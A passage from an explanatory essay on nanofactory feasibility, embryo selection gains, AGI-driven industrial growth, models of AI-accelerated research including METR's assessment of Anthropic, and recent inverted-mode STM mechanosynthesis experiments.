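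(1 − 10⁻¹⁰)^(10¹⁰) ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. If it misplaces one atom in a million, each object will contain about ten thousand mistakes. A practical factory would need either extremely reliable reactions or designs that tolerate faults and replace bad parts.

Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, and reported finding no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the Society's report discussed them, and that these cited little beyond the Smalley letters, one paper and one chemist's opinion. Those pages also seemed to address the assemblers in *Engines of creation*, which could build almost anything, rather than the more limited factory in *Nanosystems*.

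Open Philanthropy's own investigation consisted mainly of conversations with five people, including two advocates, Drexler and Chris Phoenix. The interviewees generally thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. The physicist Philip Moriarty expected it to work with only a limited range of materials. Jones doubted that anyone could use soft machines, made of materials like protein or DNA, to build the hard ones that Drexler ultimately wanted. Open Philanthropy knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation.

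A factory limited to diamond and a few similar materials might still make strong structures and very fast computers, so Moriarty's limit would reduce the technology's effects but not necessarily eliminate them. If Jones is right, the hard factory might never be built even if it is physically possible, because nobody could develop it from existing tools.

### Could people design one?

The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that a medical robot about a micrometre across might have tens of thousands of components, millions of simpler parts and many billions of atoms. A large airliner also has several million parts, and engineers designed the first jumbo jets with very little help from computers. Designers could also use nearly the same design for each of a nanofactory's millions of assembly lines, just as a memory chip contains one small circuit copied billions of times. The number of parts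 alone therefore does not make these machines too complex for people to design.

Experience with proteins is less encouraging. In 1981 Drexler proposed designing proteins to serve as parts for the first molecular machines. A typical protein has only a few thousand atoms, but designing one proved very hard, and Drexler describes the next forty years as disappointing. He credits deep learning, including the protein-structure program AlphaFold, with removing the obstacle. Several more generations of materials and devices lie between proteins and a nanofactory, and he expects design to be the bottleneck again and AI to determine how fast the work proceeds.

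The comparison may be too pessimistic. A protein is a floppy chain that has to fold into shape, while the parts in *Nanosystems* are stiff and so easier to model. Very few people have also tried to design a nanofactory. The Nanofactory Collaboration valued its members' time and equipment at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007, which would barely pay for one or two engineers. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that disagreement about feasibility and the route was holding the field back, whereas Jones mainly blamed the difficulty of the science. Because so little was spent, slow progress is weak evidence for either explanation.

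AlphaFold also falls far short of AGI, so if programs like it are enough for the remaining steps, nanotechnology would not require AGI. Debugging is harder to assess because nobody has built a nanofactory yet. Yudkowsky thought Drexler had made debugging look too easy.

### The gain from choosing an embryo

The clearest arithmetic for brain enhancement concerns embryo selection. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic creates several embryos, reads their DNA and gives each a polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score. On average, that embryo beats a random one by

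gain = *i* × *s* × *r*.

Here *i* is the selection intensity, the number of standard deviations by which the best embryo in a batch typically exceeds the batch's average. The spread *s* is the standard deviation of genetic potential among siblings, in IQ points. The accuracy *r* is the correlation between the score and that potential, and it equals 1 when the score predicts potential perfectly.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in Shulman and Bostrom's *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). It set *s*, the genetic standard deviation among siblings, at 7.5 IQ points, according to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). Studies of twins and adopted children lead to nearly the same number. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014) attributes between 50% and 80% of the variation in general intelligence to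 genes, among people who grew up in ordinary environments. At 50%, the genetic standard deviation in the population is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 points. About half of genetic variance is between siblings in the same family, so *s* is 10.6 ÷ √2, or 7.5. At 80%, *s* would be about 9.5, so Shulman and Bostrom's figure is cautious.

For ten embryos *i* is 1.54, so a perfect score would give 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. An accuracy of 0.3 would reduce this to about 3.5. Larger batches help less than one might expect:

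| Embryos | Selection intensity | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with an accuracy of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 points | 7.3 points |

Selecting from 1,000 embryos instead of 100 adds only 5.5 IQ points, even with a perfect polygenic score, because each extra embryo is less likely than the one before to be the best so far. Doubling the score's accuracy doubles the gain.

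People who disagree about the value of embryo selection largely agree on how much it could raise IQ. *How to Make Superbabies*, which focuses on more powerful methods, estimates a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical article, also gives 6 points, but as an upper limit for polygenic scores of this kind. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani et al., 2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points with the technology of the time.

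Embryo selection in real clinics would raise IQ less than the formula predicts. IVF patients typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, estimated that selecting from ten embryos with the best polygenic score available in 2016 could gain about 3 IQ points. When it modelled these losses in two groups of patients, the estimated gains were 0.39 and 0.68 points.

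Even a gain of the full 11.5 points would probably not transform the world. *SRG 4* notes that average IQ scores rose by about three points per decade for much of the twentieth century, so such a gain would equal about four decades of that rise. Those decades brought economic growth but nothing like a second industrial revolution. The comparison is loose, because higher test scores may partly reflect better schooling or familiarity with tests. Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years.

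### Repeated selection and the wait for adults

Shulman and Bostrom thought iterated embryo selection could produce much larger changes. Technicians would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos, and repeat this before any child was born. Shulman and Bostrom allowed up to six months for each round, so ten rounds would take at most five years. Ten rounds would add 115 points if each gave the full 11.5, or about 35 with an accuracy of 0.3. The true totals would be lower, because selection reduces the genetic variation available to later rounds. Technicians would also have to avoid harm from inbreeding, either by starting with many donors or by using some of the selection to remove harmful recessive variants.

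There is probably enough genetic variation for large gains in IQ. *From Genotype to Phenotype* (2021) explains that if *N* variants affect a trait, changing about √*N* of them from unfavourable to favourable moves it by one standard deviation. With 10,000 variants, that means about 100 changes, and an average person would still have thousands of unfavourable variants left. A gain of 115 IQ points is less than eight standard deviations. In the longest-running selection experiment, on maize, the lines bred for high and low oil content now differ by about 32 of the original standard deviations.

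Oil content, however, can be weighed, whereas an IQ score shows where a person stands relative to other people. Nobody has ever scored 115 points above the average, so no existing test could confirm the gain. Geneticists would also have built the polygenic scores from data on people in the ordinary range. Variants that each help a little in that range might interfere with one another, or damage health, when thousands occur together.

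Because the children would still have to grow up, producing the first researchers would take about thirty-one years, including five years of laboratory work, a pregnancy, and twenty-five years of childhood and training. Ten further rounds of selection would add only five years, so a group in a hurry would do as many rounds as possible before the first birth. It would then learn whether the early rounds had worked or done harm only after committing to the later ones. A careful group would start with a modest gain and wait about twenty years to see the result, so its first very able researchers would arrive more than fifty years after the start.

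Spreading the benefit through a whole population would take longer still. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* suggests that probably no more than about 10% of Americans would ever use IVF for this purpose. If a tenth of babies gained 11.5 points, each year's births would average a little over one point higher. It would take about sixty-five years for everyone born before the change to retire.

Most of the effect on science doesn't show up in averages, though. On a normal curve, about 1.35 people per thousand have an IQ above 145. The figure would be about 12.8 per thousand among the selected babies and about 2.5 per thousand among all babies, nearly double the original rate. With an accuracy of 0.3, the number of people above 145 would rise by only about 11%.

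### A small group of very able people

In *New Paper* (2013), which announced work by Shulman and Bostrom, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested that repeated embryo selection might be the only form of human intelligence amplification, apart from whole brain emulation, with effects large enough to change how AGI turns out. Its early products would be few and expensive, and *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* tentatively puts the cost at $1 million to $100 million.

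Greater ability seems to help even near the top of the human range. *SRG 4* cites research by Robertson and colleagues, who found that test performance predicts later careers even among students in the top 1% for quantitative ability. But a successful career is not the same as a discovery, and no study can include people far above the present range of human ability.

The world has on the order of ten million researchers. If a thousand people with enhanced brains each did as much as a hundred ordinary researchers, they would add about 1% to the world's research output. To double it, each would have to do as much as ten thousand. This crude count undervalues people like Newton, who did work that a crowd of lesser mathematicians might not have done at all. A thousand Newtons could transform mathematics or theoretical physics, but in medicine they would spend much of their time waiting for clinical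 trials.

Cloning is another way to get such a group. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimates that clones of the most able living people would score three to four standard deviations above average, and the method doesn't require knowing which genes matter. Human cloning is illegal in many places. Clones would not on average exceed the people they came from, so cloning would produce more very able people without extending the range of human ability.

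Enhancement is therefore most likely to be enough on its own if repeated embryo selection works and many parents use it. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the fixed cost of producing the embryos could be spread over many children, though these children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them. A population in which the average person was cleverer than anyone alive today would surely change the world, but probably not within the lifetimes of most of today's adults. Drugs or implants would avoid that delay if they could bring comparable gains.

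### AGI with ordinary factories

AGI could affect the physical world without new inventions. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) assumes that technology stays as it is, except that AI can do people's cognitive work and control robots. An industrial explosion is very rapid growth when robots and factories can build more robots and factories without human workers.

Today a country gains little from building far more factories than it can staff. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, much more of the output could go into growth. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

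To estimate the growth rate, Binder used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017 and what equipment it held. In his calculation, robots and computer chips replaced human labour. He then used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. Output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips made little difference, because they are a small part of total output. If half of all output went to growth and the rest to people, output doubled in 20 months.

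The early years would be slower, because the world has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. After that, ten doublings in ten years would multiply output about a thousandfold, an increase that would take 150 years at the present growth rate. This would meet the definition of transformative change even without new scientific ideas.

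A maximum growth rate assumes that output goes wherever it does most for growth. In practice growth would be slower, because owners would make mistakes and governments would refuse permits. Binder expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. He also argues that a few tasks that only people can do would limit output less than they seem to. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

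The assumption most open to doubt is that AGI could control robots well enough. Binder points out that people have long used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material, build underwater structures and perform surgery. This shows that machinery can do skilled work when something intelligent controls it, but not that robots could do every job in a supply chain cheaply and for years without breaking down.

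Growth could also level off. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) models robots that help to build other robots. If robot-run production cannot replace the robots that wear out, the number of robots depends on factories that people run. If it can, the population sustains itself, but it can grow without limit only if production gets no harder as robots multiply. Otherwise it stops growing. Binder's tables do not show which case is more realistic over many doublings, because they hold production methods constant and ignore the rising cost of raw materials as mines run down.

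Binder has some reason to expect resource limits on growth to be distant. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would slow growth only a little. Cheap oil would last until output had grown several times over, and an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a vast expansion of solar power might exhaust the easily accessible copper. But AGI could transform ordinary life well before most of these limits mattered. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings.

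*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, considers faster growth and suggests that robots might at first double in number within months. It compares later industry to fruit flies, duckweed, which can double its mass in under 48 hours, and a bacterium that can double in less than ten minutes. These organisms show that physics allows fast copying, but regulation could still slow industrial growth. Because the organisms consist of molecular machinery, they support the case for some form of nanotechnology more than the case for AGI with ordinary robots.

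Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. They divide the industrial explosion into three phases: AI directs human workers, then robots copy themselves, and finally atomically precise manufacturing takes over. An estimate of what AGI could do alone must leave out the final phase. Binder's slower estimate meets this condition because it includes no new technology.

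AGI would also change medicine, even if it never discovered a drug. Life expectancy is about thirty years higher in the longest-lived countries than in the shortest-lived, partly because the latter lack doctors, clinics and treatments that exist elsewhere. AGI could supply the expertise very cheaply, and robots could build the clinics. New treatments would come more slowly, because researchers would still have to observe a drug's effects on patients over several years.

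Drexler now considers AI more important than nanotechnology, writing in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." He expects AI to increase people's ability to design, build and operate complicated systems of every kind. Robotics, larger production capacity and automated research would all increase this ability without nanotechnology, with broadly similar results. His opinion carries some weight because he spent decades promoting nanotechnology, although AI had become his main subject by the time he wrote this.

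Drexler does not think that this requires a single superintelligent machine. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018) describes a growing collection of AI services that each do limited tasks, including developing new services. Such a collection could run factories and laboratories as well as a single mind could. He still expects nanotechnology, though "secondary", to transform how people make things, but he argues that AI would push the world in much the same direction whether or not nanotechnology arrived.

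## Models of how far AI could speed research in other fields

If AI determines how fast work on nanotechnology proceeds, as Drexler expects, the date of the first nanofactory depends on how much AI can speed up research. Economists have a standard model for estimating this roughly, but they fitted it to whole economies, and a single field may behave differently.

### Research effort and diminishing returns

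The model treats new ideas as the product of research effort and existing knowledge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a version in which technology grows each year at the rate

*g* = *α* × *S*^0.75 ÷ *A*^2.4.

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology, and *α* is a constant that fits the formula to past growth. The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work, so a hundred times as much effort brings progress only about 32 times as fast. Dividing by *A*^2.4 means that each advance makes the next one harder, because people tend to find the easy ideas first and this outweighs the help they get from existing knowledge. Both exponents come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while technology kept improving at roughly the same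 rate.

If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology eventually grows by 0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25%, a year. If AI multiplied research effort by 100 overnight, and effort then kept growing by 4% a year, progress would at first be 32 times faster than usual. It would slow as the easier ideas ran out, and after ten years it would be only about 3.5 times faster than usual. Those ten years would produce roughly 83 years' worth of ordinary progress. Growth would eventually fall back to 1.25%, with technology about 115 years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Progress would stay fast for longer only if AI's contribution kept growing.

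### A century in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI would speed research in other fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimated that the cost of running AI of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available to run it was growing 2.5-fold. Together these trends would raise AI's total research effort about 25-fold a year.

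They then considered the ten years after AI's research effort matches that of all human researchers. In their conservative scenario, developers can no longer train larger models and AI doesn't speed up its own development. AI's research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, it keeps growing 25-fold a year, or about a hundred-trillion-fold over the decade.

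MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effort would have to grow about 600-fold over a decade to fit a century of ordinary progress into it. Solving the formula for effort that grows at a steady rate gives a higher figure, about 2,700-fold. The growth in the conservative scenario is thousands of times larger than either figure, and they calculated that it would bring more than three hundred years of progress.

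Research also needs laboratories, equipment and people to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse added these as a second input, giving thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical resources 0.3, because labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If physical resources stay fixed, making progress ten times faster takes about 80 times as much thinking, compared with about 22 times in the simpler formula.

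In this version, thinking can replace experiments without limit, but each further replacement takes more thinking. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse considered a more pessimistic version, in which researchers first do all the work they can divide among themselves, and what remains increasingly consists of waiting for one experiment after another. The rate of progress then rises only with the logarithm of effort, so a ten-million-fold increase in effort makes progress about 13 times faster, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They conceded that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on this assumption, but still thought it more likely than not.

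The forecast is also an average over all fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. The same could be true if work on nanofactories made no progress, so a reader could accept the argument and still doubt that AGI would soon lead to nanotechnology.

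Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He called the result the "compressed 21st century". He argued that much of the progress in biology comes from a few widely useful discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing and cheap genome sequencing. He thought that a much larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He accepted that cells and animals take time to grow, but expected AI to find more and more ways around such limits. The tenfold figure is his judgement and was not calculated from a formula.

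### When one experiment has to wait for another

An invented example shows how much depends on the experiments. Suppose that a nanotechnology project would take people 30 years. They would spend 60% of the time, or 18 years, on design, and 40%, or 12 years, on serial experiments, which cannot start until earlier ones have finished. If AI makes design 100 times faster, the design work takes about nine weeks, but the experiments still take 12 years. The whole project goes faster by a factor of

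1 ÷ (0.60/100 + 0.40) ≈ 2.5.

If AI also halves the time that experiments take, the factor becomes

1 ÷ (0.60/100 + 0.20) ≈ 4.9.

Making design a million times faster instead of a hundred times would save only those nine weeks. The overall speed-up depends almost entirely on how much of the project is experiments and how far AI can shorten them. The table gives the speed-up for other values, with design always 100 times faster.

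| Share of time spent on experiments | Experiments no faster | Experiments twice as fast | Experiments ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2 | 17 | 53 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 9.3 | 36 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 4.9 | 22 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 16 |

The table also assumes that better design never makes an experiment unnecessary, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse's formula assumes that extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. With weights of 0.6 for design and 0.4 for experiments, the formula gives a speed-up of 100^0.6, or about 16, for the same project. People who agree on how clever AI will be and how researchers now spend their time could therefore differ sixfold in their estimates of how long a nanofactory would take to develop.

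In a forum discussion of Drexler's and Yudkowsky's views, one commenter thought AI was unlikely to speed up nanotechnology more than tenfold. The first systems would probably need very pure raw materials and break down often, so engineers would have to go through several generations of design. Some experiments would have to wait for the product of an earlier one, and others would have to wait because noise makes the behaviour of molecules hard to predict. Checking whether an experiment had worked would also be slow, since instruments that can image such small objects are extremely sensitive to vibration.

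The commenter gave no calculation, but the example suggests that even with design 100 times faster, a tenfold overall speed-up would require experiments to go about 4.3 times faster. A tenfold speed-up is therefore optimistic for anyone who thinks AI can do little to speed up experiments. Another commenter took Yudkowsky to mean that a superintelligence could do thirty years of human work on nanotechnology in a few days. That would be possible only if all the necessary experiments could also be done in that time.

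AI could speed up genetic enhancement less, because the children still have to grow up. Even if AI eliminated the five years of laboratory work in repeated embryo selection, the whole 31-year process would go only 1.2 times faster.

### Ways to shorten the experiments

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways AI could reduce the experimental share. It could simulate experiments in biochemistry, materials science and robotics, and get more out of existing data. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would also be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best ones and analysing them. Companies would have strong reasons to build more laboratories, with people doing the manual work at first and robots doing it later.

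Simulation helps most where scientists already know the rules and lack only the computing power or skill to apply them, as in the quantum chemistry of a single tool tip. It is less useful for finding out how a machine with a million parts wears out, because the simulation's designers can include only the kinds of failure they have thought of.

More laboratories help when experiments don't depend on one another. Ten laboratories can test a thousand candidate tool tips in a tenth of the time one would need. When each experiment depends on the result of the last, the extra laboratories have to run later experiments before the earlier results are known. If every experiment has two possible outcomes, a team could replace three serial experiments with seven simultaneous ones: the first experiment, two versions of the second and four of the third. Replacing ten would take 1,023. This approach would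 not work if the second experiment needed an object that the first one made. Better thinking would reduce the number of experiments, since a team that could guess most outcomes correctly could leave out most of the alternatives.

A robot can work 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as long as a technician on a forty-hour week. That is close to the factor of 4.3 required for a tenfold speed-up in the example, but the gain applies only to time an experiment spends waiting for someone to handle it. A twelve-hour chemical reaction already runs overnight, so a robot would not shorten it.

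These replies make a speed-up of 2.5 look too low for nanotechnology if AGI has money and several years to build laboratories. They are weaker for brain enhancement because it depends on long tests in people.

### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models such bottlenecks more generally. In its model economy every task is a "weak link", so even infinite output of all the other tasks would leave total output no higher than the output of the scarcest one. How strongly scarce tasks limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same formula as the nanotechnology example, and so a speed-up of 2.5. An elasticity of 0.8 gives a speed-up of about 8, and an elasticity of 1 gives MacAskill and Moorhouse's 16.

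The history of computing fits the idea of weak links. The Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that a desktop machine is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. Users' productivity has risen far less, and the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones and Tonetti found that growth depended heavily on machines taking over new tasks. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but existing machines had improved as they did, 87% of the growth in private-sector productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared.

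In one model, automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output.

Jones and Tonetti call their figures preliminary. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), published less than three weeks before the date of their paper's current version, cites the paper for very different figures: output 4% higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones and Tonetti considered, mainly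 because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner.

How far the model applies to AGI also depends on the timing of automation. Most of its weak links are tasks that people do and that machines take over gradually. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) includes deciding which hypothesis to test among its examples. An AGI could do that as well as a person. It would remove most of a laboratory's intellectual weak links at once, leaving manual work, equipment and waiting. The slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's main scenario is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after AGI arrived. Their formula is more useful than their dates, because a slow experiment can limit a project just as a slow worker can.

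### What happened in AI research

AI research is the field in which outsiders have looked most closely at the effect of AI. Its researchers need computing power to test their ideas, much as other scientists need laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed study. A small team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

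METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure was an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

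Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers.

If AI models are improving twice as fast overall, individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find more efficient methods. Only the second part depends on researchers, so doubling the overall rate requires efficiency to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the amount of experimentation stays the same, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raised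 the estimate to about ten because several months of rapid progress had already used up some of the easier ideas.

It is partly circular to cite as evidence for a bottleneck the estimate that a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity should only double the pace of progress, because Cotra used a model with a bottleneck to calculate the tenfold gain. Anthropic's staff reported informally that AI made them about twelve times as productive, which is independent of the model, but people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

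Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, started from the fact that Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and coding can partly replace their other work, this implies that they get about √8, or 2.8, times as much done. If every piece of code instead needed a fixed amount of other work, their output of code could at most have doubled, because the other work already took up half their time. The eightfold increase rules that out, provided that the new code is as useful as the old. It may be less useful, because AI tends to write longer programs for the same purpose, and people now have it write things that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

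Computing power for experiments, the other input, grew too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company has good reason to buy more of it when its researchers become more productive, and estimated that counting this increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The objection matters for nanotechnology whether or not the estimate is right, because Anthropic could respond to a shortage of experiments by buying or renting more chips, while a laboratory that needs a new kind of microscope may have to wait for someone to invent it.

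According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a smaller speed-up for the year, of only 1.15 to 1.3. Kwa and Tadepalli both used his formula for combining labour and computing power.

### Mathematics and the laboratory

The models predict that AI should speed up mathematics more than almost any other field, because almost none of the work is experimental. A computer can also check a proof written in a suitable formal language. During 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Programming comes next, since a programmer can often test a change within minutes, and the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code is consistent with that ranking. AI research as a whole, where testing an idea can take days of computing, has become about twice as fast.

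Laboratory measurements are harder to compare because most cover a single step of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce the protein structures that AlphaFold predicted in one year, but biologists still have to make the proteins and find out what they do. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) described a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days in search of better catalysts for making hydrogen from water, with software choosing each batch based on earlier results. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji et al., 2025) reviewed published tests of such systems in materials science and found that the median system needed about a sixth as many experiments as a simpler search method to reach the same result.

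If a sixfold saving applied to all the experiments in the nanotechnology example, and design went 100 times faster, the project would go about 14 times faster. But the systems in the review searched for the best mixture or setting in experiments that their builders already knew how to automate. Much of the work on a nanofactory would be finding out how to do an experiment at all.

As the models predict, AI's effect is larger in mathematics than in software and larger in software than in AI research, with few signs of a comparable change across whole laboratory projects. The sizes of the gaps are much less certain, because a count of solved problems, a count of lines of code and an index of benchmark scores are different kinds of measurement. The best-known successes in mathematics are also a selected sample, since they come from problems that AI turned out to be able to solve.

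The order may also arise partly because AI is better at mathematics than at laboratory science. Developers can train AI intensively on mathematics and programming because computers can mark the answers automatically, millions of times a day. They cannot mark a proposed chemistry experiment as easily. Both explanations fit the pattern of 2026, but they lead to different predictions. If weaker skill is the main reason laboratory science lags, the gap should narrow as AI gets better at designing experiments. If the experiments themselves are the main reason, better AI will soon stop making much difference to a project like the one in the example, and progress will depend on how quickly people or robots can build and run laboratories.

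## Laboratory progress towards molecular nanotechnology, with and without AI

Two kinds of experiment could lead to a nanofactory. In one, researchers use a microscope probe to press single molecules together, and they have so far worked almost entirely without AI. In the other, researchers design proteins or DNA strands that fold into machine parts, and they now use AI for much of the protein design. Comparing progress in the two is only a rough test of whether nanotechnology needs AI, because the technical problems differ and protein design also draws on the drug industry's money and staff.

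### A microscope turned upside down

The work closest to Drexler's idea of mechanosynthesis comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa. According to a biographical note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, one of its principal scientists joined its forerunner, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2008, and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought the business in 2017. Freitas and Merkle, who had led the Nanofactory Collaboration, co-wrote the company's main papers. Wang, an early investor, reports in *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers* that the Canadian government agreed to contribute $40 million and that the company's first intended application was forgery-proof documents. The government's contribution would have funded the Nanofactory Collaboration for more than a century at its 2001 to 2007 spending rate.

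An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) moves a sharp metal tip across a surface at a distance of less than a nanometre. A small voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and the current rises steeply as the gap narrows. The microscope moves the tip up and down to keep the current constant, which traces the height of the surface atom by atom. Physicists have used such tips to move atoms since about 1990. But they seldom know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, and the end can change whenever the tip touches something, so the tip is an unreliable chemical tool.

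*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) deals with this by swapping the roles of probe and surface. The moving probe is blunt and ends in a flat face of crystalline silicon tens of nanometres across. Tall molecules are thinly scattered on the surface below, and each acts as a sharp tip pointing upwards. Passing the probe over one of these molecules produces an image of the probe. The probe is also the workpiece, so the researchers can change it with one molecule and inspect the change with another.

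Each molecule has a rigid cage, mostly of carbon, with a germanium atom at the top. Three legs bond the cage to the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms stands on the germanium. An iodine atom caps the pair and keeps it from reacting too early. To remove one hydrogen atom from the probe, the team works through these steps:

1. Heat the probe to 1,200 °C for about five minutes, which cleans and flattens its end, then coat it with hydrogen.
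2. At 4.4 kelvin and in an ultra-high vacuum, find a molecule that gives a clear picture of the probe.
3. Raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off. The picture jumps in height by about 0.2 nanometres and loses some detail.
4. Line up the exposed carbon with the chosen hydrogen atom and set the voltage to zero.
5. Move the two surfaces 0.2 nanometres closer, pull back and take another picture. If nothing has changed, repeat the push 0.05 nanometres deeper.
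6. When the picture changes, move to a fresh molecule and use it to check the result.

Setting the voltage to zero matters because an electric current can also knock hydrogen off silicon, as physicists have known since the 1990s. Without a current, the push itself has to cause the reaction. Barrera and colleagues calculated that when the surfaces are 0.1 nanometres too far apart, the hydrogen atom must cross an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, thousands of times the thermal energy available at 4 kelvin. The barrier disappears as the surfaces move closer together, and the hydrogen then moves to the carbon, to which it binds more strongly.

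The push removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials, but it was the intended atom in only 20, so the chemistry was more reliable than the aim. In the one failed removal, the molecule apparently broke, and the next push went too deep and stripped a larger patch. The team then tried to remove a second hydrogen atom to form a particular pair of bare sites, and succeeded in 21 of 24 attempts. At these rates, about five pairs in eight would come out as planned.

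### Placing carbon

Taking atoms away is easier than adding them, because a tool that adds an atom has to release it. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (May 2026) that the same molecule could add carbon atoms. They used voltage pulses to expose two neighbouring silicon atoms on the probe, pressed an uncapped molecule against the site at zero voltage, and pulled it away. The pair of carbon atoms came off the germanium and stayed on the silicon. Pressing another molecule against a carbon pair already in place added two more carbon atoms, making a chain of four.

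| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place another pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
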